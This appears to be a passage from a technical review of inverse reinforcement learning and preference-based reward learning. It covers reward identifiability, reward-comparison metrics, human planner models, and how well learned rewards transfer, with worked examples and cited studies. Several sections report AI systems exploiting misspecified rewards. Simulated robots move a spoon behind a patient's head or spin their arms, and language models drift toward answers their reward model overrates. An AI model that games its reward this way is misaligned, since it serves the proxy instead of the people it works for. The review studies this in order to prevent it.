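Peltola and colleagues' mixture model is the most convincing compromise so far because it adds only one parameter, the probability that the person is teaching. If the person is honest, the program does about as well as a simple one. But the model accounts for only the strategies in the mixture, so it doesn't cover a person exploring the system, who is neither teaching nor honest in the model's sense.

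Changing the interface might be easier than modelling the user's strategy. If the commuter had a button for "show me more routes like this", she could rate route A as 5 and still get to route B. A second button for "just trying it out" would let her drive the forest road without the program counting it as a preference. An experiment could give half the participants these buttons and compare how well the program predicts each group's later choices.

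## What behaviour cannot reveal about a reward

An extra button helps only if the commuter would press it under one possible reward and not under another. Some pairs of rewards lead to the same behaviour in every situation a program can observe, so no number of recorded trips or well-chosen questions will distinguish them. Whether this does harm depends on how the program will use the reward.

### Scale and noise

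In the softmax rule, only the product of β and the reward affects the probabilities. Suppose the commuter prefers the lake road to the motorway by 2, and β = 0.5. She then takes the lake road with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5 × 2)), or 73 percent. If she prefers it by 1 and β = 1, the probability is also 73 percent. Longer tasks don't remove this ambiguity, because halving every reward halves every Q-value, and doubling β exactly cancels that. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for learning how people choose routes and activities, lists the ambiguity among the limits on what can be inferred from choices. In the extreme case, someone who takes each road half the time may value them equally, or may not be paying attention.

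The problem doesn't affect how a navigation program ranks routes, since both versions of the reward give the same ranking. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the choice between versions to the choice between dollars and cents. The scale matters once the program has to weigh the reward against a penalty that was set separately. Suppose the program can suggest the lake road only by interrupting a phone call, and its designer set the penalty for an interruption at 1.5. The program should interrupt her if her preference for the lake road is 2, but not if it is 1.

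To settle this, the program needs choices in which she weighs the outside drawback herself, such as choosing between the lake road with an interruption and the motorway without one. The left-turn example already works this way, because it measures her penalty for a turn in minutes.

Her errors show how strong her preferences are. If she picks the lake road over the motorway 73 percent of the time and over the city centre 95 percent of the time, the difference in reward between the lake road and the city centre is about three times that between the lake road and the motorway, whatever β is. If she never made an error, her choices would reveal only the order in which she ranks the routes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. With a known β and unlimited softmax comparisons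 between all possible pieces of a trip, a program can recover the reward of every possible move. Error-free comparisons are consistent with more reward functions. The advantage depends on her errors following the softmax rule exactly, since under another rule 95 percent would correspond to a different gap.

### Rewards tied to one layout

A visitor stands in a corridor with two doors. The left door leads to room A, which is worth 1 to her, and the right door leads to room B, which is worth 0. One learner stores "room A is worth 1", and another stores "left is worth 1". Both predict that she will usually go left, and both assign the same likelihood to any record of her choices. If someone then swaps the doors, so that left leads to room B and right leads to room A, the first learner recommends going right, while the second still recommends going left.

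The second learner's mistake can hide even when every outcome has occurred. Two rewards R₁ and R₂ fit equally well if each action has the same expected reward under both:

Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′), where each sum is over next states s′.

Suppose room A is worth 1 and room B is worth 0. Going left leads to A 80 percent of the time and going right leads there 20 percent of the time, so the two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.2. A learner could wrongly conclude that going left is worth 0.75 if it ends in A and 1 if it ends in B, because the average is still 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. If the probabilities are then swapped, this learner values going left at 0.95 and going right at 0.8, while the true values are 0.2 and 0.8.

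*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* also proves that this error has no limit. For any values assigned to the actions whose consequences have changed, some reward fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives those actions those values in the new layout. The proof needs a reward that can depend on where a move ends as well as on the starting state and the action. A rule that only rooms can have value would exclude "left is worth 1", but such a rule may be wrong, as it is for the commuter, who cares about the turn itself.

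Missing information causes a similar confusion. According to the route-choice review, if the model leaves out part of the state, the learned reward can reflect the person's beliefs and constraints as well as her preferences. If the commuter avoids a bridge only when the radio reports a queue, and the program has no data on those reports, it will infer that she dislikes the bridge. That reward may predict her routes well enough while the queues persist, but not after they go away.

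### How many numbers stay free

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a given policy. They assumed that the program knows β, γ, the transition probabilities and the exact probability π(a | s) of each action, and that the person allows for her own later randomness when she plans. The rewards that fit are then

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) / β + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

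where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives exactly one reward, and v(s) is then the value she expects from state s onwards. Setting v to zero everywhere gives a learner like the one that stored "left is worth 1", because it puts the whole preference on the action and none on where the action leads.

Börlange has 20,199 states with six actions in each, so the reward has 121,194 numbers. The six action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy has only 100,995 independent numbers. This leaves 20,199 degrees of freedom in the reward, one for each state, which matches the number of potentials in potential-based shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

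Shaping does not affect the recommended route in any layout as long as the program stores the potential of the state where each move ends. The formula above instead averages that potential over the old transitions. If the program stores only this average for each action and the roads then change, the shaping terms no longer cancel and may alter the recommended route.

A search over three weights avoids most of this freedom, because three weights can't represent 20,199 separate potentials. Another remedy is to assume that the reward of one action is known in every state, for example that waiting is always worth 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this kind of rule. Both remedies narrow the possible rewards by assumption, so they are only as good as the reasons for thinking that only three things matter to the driver or that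 waiting is worth 0.

### Watching the same person in different tasks

Swapping the doors provides evidence about whether the visitor cares about the room or the direction, which no record from the old layout could provide. With β = 1, she goes left 73 percent of the time before the swap. Afterwards, she goes left 27 percent of the time if she cares about the room and 73 percent if she cares about the direction.

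In Amin and Singh's example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Her path there doesn't show whether another square, y, is also worth something to her. In mazes with different walls, she goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. This shows that y has value to her and limits how much less it can be worth than x.

They also asked how few experiments would be enough if the experimenter could set the transitions at will. Their procedure has two stages:

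1. It finds the person's best and worst states by letting her choose between pairs of states. One experiment can test many separate pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates.
2. In every other state, it offers her a choice between staying there and a gamble, which leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If she is indifferent at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1. A binary search finds α for all the states in parallel.

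With 100 states and a tolerance of 0.01, this takes about 20 experiments. But it requires a person who always acts optimally, whose reward depends only on the state, and who shows what she would do in all 100 states. It also requires an experimenter who can send her anywhere. In a more realistic simulation, the experimenter could only put up walls in a 10 × 10 maze with rewards from 0 to 10. The best estimate from any single maze still had an average error of more than 5 on its worst square.

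Cao and colleagues proved that two tasks can be enough for someone who follows the softmax rule. Each task has its own unknown v, but the formula must give the same reward for both. With 100 states and five actions, that makes 500 equations for 200 unknowns. If the actions' consequences vary enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. If all five actions in a state always had the same result, only 100 of the equations would be independent, and the reward would stay ambiguous. When two tasks are almost the same, the equations may have a single solution in theory, but small errors in the estimated probabilities can change it a lot. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a matrix-rank test for whether a given set of tasks is enough. It also covers rewards that are weighted sums of features, like the Börlange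 driver's.

Comparing people with two different discount factors can replace comparing behaviour in two layouts. A patient and an impatient person with the same reward give the same weight to what they get now but different weights to what they get later, so comparing them separates immediate from later reward. However, it is difficult to know how patient each person is. In a toy task with two experts, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found, for each pair of discount factors tried, a reward that reproduced both experts' behaviour. About 40 percent of those rewards did badly on new tasks.

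Kim and colleagues (2021) showed in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a deadline can also help. Only the immediate reward matters on the last step, while future rewards also matter on earlier steps, so a person's behaviour changes over time much as it would if her discount factor changed. Suppose she moves around a chequered board and every move takes her to a neighbouring square. All paths from the same start then visit red and black squares in the same order, so adding 1 to the reward for every red square doesn't change her behaviour. If she can also stay where she is, paths differ in how long they spend on red squares, which removes the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues proved an extension of this result, which implies that an 11-step deadline is enough on a 6 × 6 board if she starts in a corner and can wait there. She must know about the deadline and plan for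 it, so a recording that merely stops after 11 steps isn't enough.

### Comparing two rewards

Even when researchers know the true reward in a test, they need a fair way to measure how close an inferred reward is to it. Comparing the numbers directly is misleading, as Skalse and Abate objected, but comparing only the resulting behaviour misses some errors. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the program wrongly infers that C is better than B. The program still goes to A, so the mistake doesn't show until A becomes unreachable and the program picks C, the worst option.

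Their distance, EPIC, is one of the alignment metrics that Ellis and colleagues used to choose questions. It first removes shaping by replacing each reward with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where S, S′ and A are independent random draws of two states and an action. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers the reward for every move out of s, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s, which the formula subtracts. The remaining terms do the same for s′ and for constants, so all the shaping cancels.

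EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen collection of moves. The distance is √((1 − ρ) / 2), which is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and 1 for exact opposites. Suppose that after the adjustment A, B and C are worth 4, 2 and 0 to the user, while the program learned 4, 0 and 2. The correlation and the distance are both 0.5, although both rewards lead to A. If the program had learned 2, 1 and 0, the distance would be 0. That is right for choosing among the three, but it doesn't help with the interrupted phone call, where the scale matters.

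The distance can miss errors in a reward if the collection of moves used to compute it doesn't cover them. Gleave and colleagues built a reward for a maze that was correct everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. With moves from an expert, who never went near the spot, the distance was 0.00005. With random moves it was 0.017, and with a mixture of expert and random moves it was 0.40. A policy trained on this reward scored −30, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. They also proved an upper limit on how much true reward a program can lose by following the inferred one, even in environments it has never encountered. With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, rewards of typical size 1 and a collection that covers all moves equally, the limit can be as high as 8 million times the distance, which is too loose to be of much use in any realistic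 case.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC also relies on transitions unlike any in the training data, where a learned reward may be inaccurate. In *STARC* (2023), Skalse, Motwani and colleagues proposed distances that use the real transition probabilities and give both upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss. They showed that EPIC gives neither limit under their measure of loss.

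In the corridor's original layout, a STARC distance treats "room A is worth 1" and "left is worth 1" as the same reward, because they rank all policies there identically. EPIC separates them if its collection of transitions includes going left into room B, which can't happen until someone swaps the doors. STARC therefore suits a program that will stay in a known layout, while EPIC suits one that might have to work in a different layout.

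### Goals and errors

Watching someone in more tasks helps only if the program has an accurate model of how she turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a reward R and a planner p, which can be any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner includes all her biases and limits. The program observes only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

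For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed policy. These four explanations of the commuter's drives all predict the same behaviour in every town:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Fewer left turns | Looks for good routes, with some human biases |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed set of habits |
| To do exactly what she does | Takes whatever action is rewarded at once |
| More left turns | Looks for good routes, but gets every comparison backwards |

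Simplicity gives little reason to prefer the first explanation in the table over the other three. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward. Any such program can also compute her policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into the second or third explanation. Those two are therefore never much longer than the shortest explanation. The fourth is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple as the first.

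They then argue that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one. It has to specify every bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple account. This claim about length is a conjecture. A sensible explanation could be very long and still be the shortest available, because human behaviour is complicated and something in the brain has to produce it. If so, the second and third explanations would be slightly longer than the true one, and a preference for simplicity would count against them.

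The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss. If each extra bit of program halves the prior probability, a ten-bit difference would favour the shorter version by about a thousand to one, but the shorter version isn't necessarily right. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by Armstrong, explains why more data can't correct the choice: evidence never changes the relative probability of two theories that make the same predictions. This is harmless in physics, where either theory will do, but a navigation program that picked the wrong one would fill the commuter's drive with left turns.

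One reply is that modest assumptions about people are enough, and they do rule out the absurd cases. In the softmax rule, reversing the signs of both the reward and β leaves every probability unchanged, so requiring β to be positive rules out the reversed commuter. The rule also excludes someone who has no wants and follows fixed habits, because under it a person with no wants would choose at random. All the methods based on softmax or probit choices already make this kind of assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann accept the point. They call such assumptions normative, because the assumptions define what counts as an error and can't come from observation alone, and they suggest looking for a minimal set.

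The reply is less convincing for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway on 80 percent of mornings and β = 0.5. She may prefer the motorway by 2.8, or she may prefer the lake road by 1 while habit adds 3.8 to whichever road she has used most in the past month. Both descriptions fit a reasonable person. If roadworks close the motorway for a month, the first description predicts that she will go back to taking it 80 percent of the time afterwards, and the second predicts only 8 percent. But this test relies on the program's assumption that a habit takes a month to form. If her habit took ten years to form and a month hardly affects it, she will go back to the motorway and the program will wrongly record a preference for it.

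Asking her which road she prefers doesn't avoid the argument, since an answer is an action too, and people can misjudge what they want. But her answer adds a different kind of evidence, and it's reasonable to assume that people's answers and driving habits rarely go wrong in the same way. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse says researchers should probably give up on inverse reinforcement learning if a roughly accurate human model doesn't lead to a roughly accurate reward.

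### What the posterior leaves out

A Gaussian process can represent some of these ambiguities. Suppose it models the utilities of two unrelated routes, f(a) and f(b), each with a prior standard deviation of 1. Comparisons between the routes reveal only f(a) − f(b), so the standard deviation of f(a) + f(b) stays at 1.41 after any number of answers. This correctly reflects that comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to both utilities.

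The program's uncertainty doesn't cover anything its designer has fixed. Suppose the commuter prefers the lake road by 2 on the scale the designer used for the interruption, and her β is 0.5, but the designer has fixed β at 1. After 1,000 choices, the program will estimate the gap at about 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which puts the true value 14 standard deviations away.

When the Gaussian process models the loss instead, evaluating more settings of θ doesn't test the assumed human model or the assumed family of rewards. A designer can add β or a habit strength to the parameters so that the posterior includes uncertainty about them. If two settings predict the same behaviour, their relative probability still comes entirely from the prior.

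A close fit is weak evidence for the family when the reward is flexible. For any policy that gives every action at least a small chance, Cao and colleagues' formula gives a reward that reproduces it, even if the person isn't following the softmax rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that the fitted reward is still well defined under a wrong human model, but it may not be the person's own. A harder test is to fit the reward before the doors are swapped, then predict what the visitor does afterwards. The reward "left is worth 1" would fail that test if she cares about the rooms, but a model with both her reward and her planner reversed would pass.

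## Whether inferred rewards hold in new settings

Most studies test inferred rewards in easier ways than by swapping the doors. When researchers say that a reward generalises, they may mean that it passed any one of five tests:

| Test | What the commuter's program has to do |
|---|---|
| Further behaviour | Predict which roads she takes next week |
| Held-out comparisons | Predict which of two new routes she says she prefers |
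| New constraints | Choose a route for her while the motorway is closed |
| New environment | Choose routes for her in another town |
| New person | Choose routes for her neighbour after a few answers |

A reward can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a table of her habits would predict next week's drives well but would be useless in another town.

The studies with real people mostly used the easier tests. Sandholtz and colleagues predicted held-out rounds of each person's search, and Kangasrääsiö and colleagues predicted eye movements from a model fitted to task times. Bıyık and colleagues predicted held-out comparisons. The 2019 menu study fitted a model to ten people and tested it on nine others, but it fitted only the ten people's limits and kept their rewards fixed. Ellis and colleagues and Villin and colleagues used inferred rewards in new environments, but with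 simulated people. Balakrishnan and colleagues measured BO-IRL's success in the same tasks that supplied the demonstrations, so their success rates don't show whether the rewards would work elsewhere.

### Separating the device from the person

Suppose a program learns that someone prefers a stiffness of 5 on her prosthetic knee. If she gets a different knee, a stiffness of 5 may feel quite different, and the program has to start again. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) avoid this by splitting the problem in two:

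settings x → outcomes o(x) → reward r(o).

The outcomes are measurements of the person, such as how much energy she uses while walking. One model predicts the outcomes of each setting, and the other predicts how much she values those outcomes. On another device, the program would have to relearn the first model, but it could do so from measurements, without asking her anything. It could keep the second model, just as a program that has learned "room A is worth 1" can keep that reward after someone swaps the doors.

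In each round, the person tries new settings, sensors measure the outcomes, and she says whether she prefers these settings to the previous ones. The program then updates both models. The outcome model's predictions have the same form as a Gaussian process mean, and the model separates uncertainty that more trials could reduce from measurement noise. The reward model is a Gaussian process over outcomes, which the program fits to her comparisons using Laplace's approximation. After the last round, the program picks the settings with the highest expected reward.

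The method also gives recent measurements more weight, to allow for people getting used to a device. It assumes that a person's bodily response changes while their reward stays the same.

### Boundary lookahead

Information gain works less well here because the program can choose only the settings, not the outcomes. A comparison between two particular outcomes might be very informative, but the program might be unable to predict which settings would produce them. Park and Collins therefore designed a rule, called boundary lookahead, that scores a trial by how much it would help with other comparisons. The boundary is the set of outcomes she would like exactly as much as those of the previous trial.

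With eight settings to adjust, the rule works as follows:

1. Draw 4,000 random combinations of settings. Select 32 targets for which it is unclear whether she would prefer them to the previous trial, favouring those whose outcomes the program could learn to predict better.
2. Make a shortlist of up to 24 candidates for the next trial. Most come from the top of the same ranking, but a few have very uncertain outcomes and a few are random.
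3. For each candidate, work out how both models would change if she preferred it to the previous trial, and how they would change if she didn't.
4. Choose the candidate that is expected to leave the least uncertainty about the 32 targets.

Let U be the average information, in bits, that the program could still gain from comparing the targets with the previous trial. If p is the probability that she prefers candidate x, and U₊ and U₋ are the averages that would remain after each answer, the score is

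BL(x) = U − [pU₊(x) + (1 − p)U₋(x)].

For example, suppose U is 0.30 bits. Her answer on candidate A would give 0.50 bits about A, but A is unlike the targets, so U would fall only to 0.29 whatever she answered, and A scores 0.01. Her answer on candidate B would give only 0.35 bits about B, but B resembles many of the targets. If p is 0.6 and the remaining averages are 0.20 and 0.25, B scores 0.30 − (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.08, so boundary lookahead selects B even though information gain would select A.

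### Results with simulated people

Park and Collins tested the method on 30 simulated people, with eight settings and eight outcomes. They drew each person's responses and rewards at random from smooth, nonlinear functions, and added noise to the settings, measurements and answers. They then tested the program on equal numbers of comparisons from four ranges of reward gap, the smallest being 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

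To predict 90 percent of these comparisons correctly, the program needed 958 random questions, 563 chosen by information gain, or 413 chosen by boundary lookahead. At two minutes per trial, even 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours. But when the test included only comparisons with gaps of at least 0.08, boundary lookahead needed about 50 questions, about as many as each participant in the prosthetic-leg study answered per method.

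The harder test required so many more questions partly because the simulated people often got close comparisons wrong. They chose the worse option 24 percent of the time when the two options differed by 0.02, but 0.2 percent of the time when they differed by 0.08. A wearer who can barely feel a difference is hardly affected if the program misjudges it, so the figure of 50 is probably more relevant for choosing comfortable settings.

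Information gain also did worse as the number of outcomes grew, and with the largest number tested it needed more questions than random choice. Boundary lookahead kept its advantage. Its predictions of outcomes were also about as accurate as those from random questions, while those from information gain were less accurate.

One concern is that the simulated people's reward functions resembled the smooth functions that the program assumed. Park and Collins repeated the test with three other kinds of function. After 1,000 questions, the error was between 6.4 and 7.7 percent, compared with 6.9 percent for the kind the program assumed.

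They also tried a reward model that was a weighted sum of the outcomes. It stopped improving before its error fell to 10 percent, which isn't surprising because they had made the simulated rewards nonlinear. The result shows how much accuracy a linear model would lose if people's rewards are nonlinear in the same way, but not whether they are.

### Choosing again under new constraints

After 1,000 questions, Park and Collins restricted the device in 210 ways. Each restriction confined four of the eight settings to the low, middle or high third of their range. The program then chose the best settings still allowed, without asking more questions or updating its models.

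Boundary lookahead gave the smallest average loss of reward across the 210 sets, but it did about as well as information gain when all settings were available. This is further evidence that the best way to ask questions depends on how the program will use the reward, and that a test with all settings available can fail to show differences between methods.

All 210 sets belonged to the same device, so the link between settings and outcomes never changed. Another device could produce combinations of outcomes that the person had never compared, and the program would have to extrapolate her reward. Transfer between devices is a good reason for the design, but nobody has tested it. Park and Collins did not simulate a second device and have not yet run a human trial.

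Park and Collins tested what happens when the program measures the wrong outcomes. Leaving out outcomes the person cared about sharply increased the error on held-out comparisons, while adding outcomes she didn't care about increased it only modestly. They therefore suggest including any outcome that is moderately likely to matter. This advice may be less safe than these results imply, because held-out comparisons can miss the harm done by including an extra outcome.

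### Rewards that fit for the wrong reasons

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements of simulated robots. The true reward function, which was known, determined which movement was better. The researchers then trained a new policy on each learned reward and compared it with a policy trained on the true reward.

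| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the successful one, so poor training of the policies doesn't explain these failures.

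In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. If the spoon's position is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, a reward for lowering the position and a reward for getting closer to the mouth rank all movements that stay in front the same way. The network learned something like the first, so the robot could get more reward by moving the spoon behind the patient's head than by feeding the patient. A better fit had similarly led the Fetch-Reach robot to stop short of its target.

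In the reaching task, extra features made the robot behave much worse. The true reward did not depend on how fast the joints moved, but fast movements in the recordings were slightly more likely to be good, so the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved the robot's behaviour but only slightly improved the learned reward's accuracy on held-out comparisons. This may explain why extra outcomes seemed fairly harmless in the simulations by Park and Collins, who judged them by the error on held-out comparisons.

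Missing features were a serious problem in both studies. When the network couldn't observe the food, the feeding robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent when the network could observe the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99 percent of the time without observing the food, so the missing information impaired reward learning rather than the robot's ability to do the task.

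Tien and colleagues used neural networks and mostly fixed sets of comparisons. A Gaussian process with a few features should be less vulnerable, because its estimate returns to the prior mean far from the data instead of continuing to rise. But it can still follow a misleading trend just beyond the data, and it cannot account for features that nobody measured.

### Asking about situations that haven't happened

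A single question about a spoon behind the patient's head would have exposed the mistake, but a program that asks only about observed behaviour would never ask it.

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a program that invents the behaviour it asks about. The program first learns from random exploration how the world responds to actions. It then composes hypothetical movements and asks the person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It uses four acquisition functions, which look for movements that

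- divide a group of reward models, so that their predictions disagree;
- have the highest predicted reward, to catch bad behaviour that the reward wrongly encourages;
- have the lowest predicted reward, to collect examples of danger;
- differ most from those already labelled.

In one test, a simulated robot learned its reward while starting from the lower left corner of a square, near its goal. It then had to reach the goal from the upper right corner, next to a trap. Two programs used questions only about places the robot visited during training. They learned nothing about the trap because the robot hardly ever went near it. From the new corner, their robots never reached the goal and fell into the trap 75 percent of the time. A third program used questions about hypothetical movements. It learned to recognise the whole trap without the robot visiting it, and its robot avoided the trap in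 the test.

This success came mainly from being able to ask about the trap at all, rather than from the four acquisition functions. A program that asked about random positions anywhere on the map also learned to recognise the regions, though more slowly.

Reddy and colleagues also varied how realistic the hypothetical movements had to be. In the trap test, the program needed to invent movements that were impossible from the starting point used in training. In a car-racing game, where training and testing were alike, it did best with realistic movements. The people in these tests were simulated and could label any movement correctly. A real person might not know how to label an impossible drive, and someone with a prosthetic knee can't judge how a setting feels without trying it.

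### Does held-out accuracy predict good behaviour?

An inferred reward can rank nearly every pair of options correctly and still lead to a bad choice. Suppose a program ranks 1,000 routes perfectly, except that it puts the worst route first. It gets only the 999 pairs that include that route wrong, out of 499,500, so it predicts 99.8 percent of comparisons correctly. But if it can choose any route, it picks the worst one.

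If the program chooses from five random routes instead, the worst route is among them only 0.5 percent of the time. Otherwise, the program picks the best of the five. So held-out accuracy is a better guide when the program chooses from a few ordinary options than when it searches a huge space for the highest predicted reward.

Research on language models fits this pattern. Developers often train these models with a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are expected to like them. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that a reward model's accuracy on the benchmark's comparisons strongly predicted how well it picks the best of several answers. When developers used the reward model for training, the result also depended on whether the reward model came from the same family as the model being trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that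 training can move a model towards the answers whose reward the reward model overestimates.

The harm also depends on the kind of error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that scoring a mediocre answer too low can speed up learning, because otherwise the model may get stuck on it. They adjusted ranking accuracy to give more weight to harmful errors. The adjusted scores usually predicted performance after training better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

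Researchers who use simulated people know the true reward, so they often measure something other than performance in new settings. In *Do we use the Right Measure?*, Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023) examined two common measures: how similar the learned weights are to the true ones, and how much true reward the robot collects in the training situation.

In one example, a user cares equally about a short path and a smooth one, so the true weights are 0.5 and 0.5. One estimate gives shortness 0.4 and smoothness 0.6, and another gives the reverse, so they are equally close to the truth. For one destination, the estimate that favours smoothness gives a path 1 percent worse than the best, and the estimate that favours shortness gives one 9 percent worse. For another destination, the estimate that favours smoothness gives a path 5 percent worse than the best, and the other gives one 0 percent worse.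 One could not tell which estimate was better for the second destination from the weights or from the result for the first.

They proved that both measures can be arbitrarily misleading in the worst case, then tested them on three robot tasks with random users and random estimates. The table gives average correlations, where 1 would mean that one measure predicts the other perfectly.

| Task | Similar weights and reward collected | Reward in training and in a new situation |
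|---|---|---|
| Steering around people | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Driving in traffic | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Training results can carry over well, as they did in the drink-serving task, but there too the correlation was sometimes negative for particular users and situations. The estimates were random weights rather than the output of a learning algorithm, so the correlations might be different if only fairly good estimates were compared.

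Wilde and Alonso-Mora did not test held-out accuracy. They note that it suits studies of real people because it needs only their answers, but that it is indirect and depends on which comparisons are in the test. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) makes similar points about the likelihood of held-out answers, and describes it as more useful for comparing methods. The best direct evidence comes from Tien and colleagues, who found that rewards with accuracy above 90 percent could still fail almost completely.

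A more reliable check is to train a new policy from scratch with the finished reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed that a reward can fail this test even when it seems fine judged by the policy that trained alongside it. They recommend making the test standard. For the commuter's program, this would mean using the finished reward to plan routes in several new towns and having her judge them.

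### Serving a new person

A reward learned from one person may not suit another, but part of what a program has learned may still be useful. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, modelled person h's reward for an option x as

r_h(x) = w_h · φ(x).

The features φ are the same for everyone, but each person has their own weights w_h. A neural network learns the features from many people's comparisons, each labelled with the person who made it. For a new person, the program keeps the features and fits only the weights, which is a simple calculation. For example, features learned from many drivers might capture scenery and stress, and the neighbour's comparisons would determine how much each matters to him.

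Barreto and colleagues tested this on language-model answers with 500 new simulated people. Each person liked or disliked each of 13 properties, such as length, and the program wasn't told what the properties were. After ten comparisons from a new person, it predicted about 70 percent of that person's other comparisons correctly, and it adapted well with 30. When the program learned its features without being told who made each comparison, fitting weights to the new person hardly helped. Pooling everyone's comparisons had apparently hidden the properties that people disagreed about.

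They also used the rewards to choose among as many as 40 answers per prompt. New people preferred answers chosen with the adapted reward more often than those chosen with an average reward, and the adapted reward's advantage grew with the number of answers.

To serve new people, it is better to ask many people a few questions each than a few people many. If m people answer n questions each, the standard error of the program's measured loss is

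√[(within / n + between) / m],

where "within" is the average variance of the loss for one person and "between" is the variance of the average loss across people. Suppose these are 0.08 and 0.02. With 10,000 answers from ten people, the standard error is 0.045. With one answer from each of 10,000 people, it is 0.003. Asking the same ten people more questions would never get it much below 0.045.

The method has not been tested on real individuals. Instead, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models that developers had trained on human preferences, 8 for one dataset and 10 for another. They held out each model in turn to act as the new person and gave the method 50 of its answers. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. However, these models represent averages over many people, and a real person could care about something that nobody in the training group cared about,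 which the shared features would not capture.

### An experiment with real users

No study has run all five tests on the same people. A study that did could test about 50 people on two powered leg braces with the same sensors but different controls.

Each wearer would answer 100 questions on brace A over several days. The program would learn from 80 of the answers and try to predict the other 20. The experimenters would ask some questions twice, because a program can't be expected to predict people better than they agree with themselves. They would then freeze the reward and run the remaining tests:

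- **Further behaviour.** The wearer gets a dial and uses brace A for a week, and the program predicts which settings she will keep.
- **New constraints.** The experimenters lock half the settings, and the program chooses the rest.
- **New environment.** The program measures the outcomes of 30 settings on brace B, asks no questions, and chooses settings using the frozen reward.
- **New person.** The program learns shared features from 49 wearers and adapts to the remaining one with ten answers.

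The test on brace B matters most. Each wearer would spend a week with the program's settings and a week with the settings that suit the average wearer, in random order and without knowing which is which, and then decide which to keep. If 70 percent of all wearers would keep the program's settings, a test with 50 people would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference from an even split. A third week, with settings learned from scratch on brace B in the same amount of wearing time, would show whether reusing the reward works better than starting over.

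The weeks of wear also address a problem that *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. If researchers judge a reward by the same kind of human approval that trained it, the test shares the training data's errors. Someone who likes a springy setting for a minute will approve of it again in a one-minute test but may not keep it for a week.

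If the program's choice failed on brace B, the experimenters could find out why by having each wearer make 20 new comparisons on that brace and measuring the outcomes. If the frozen reward predicted her answers from those outcomes, the program's predictions of what the settings would do were probably wrong. If the reward didn't predict her answers, it had failed to transfer, perhaps because she cares about something the sensors don't measure.

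## Scaling beyond a few parameters

Each wearer in the leg-brace experiment would answer 100 questions about a device with a few settings, but a walking robot's controller can have a hundred parameters, and an image generator works with thousands of numbers. Researchers disagree about whether Bayesian optimization can handle problems of that size. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) use neural networks instead of Gaussian processes, which they argue scale poorly. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) got good results from Gaussian processes on problems with thousands of parameters.

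### Three separate costs

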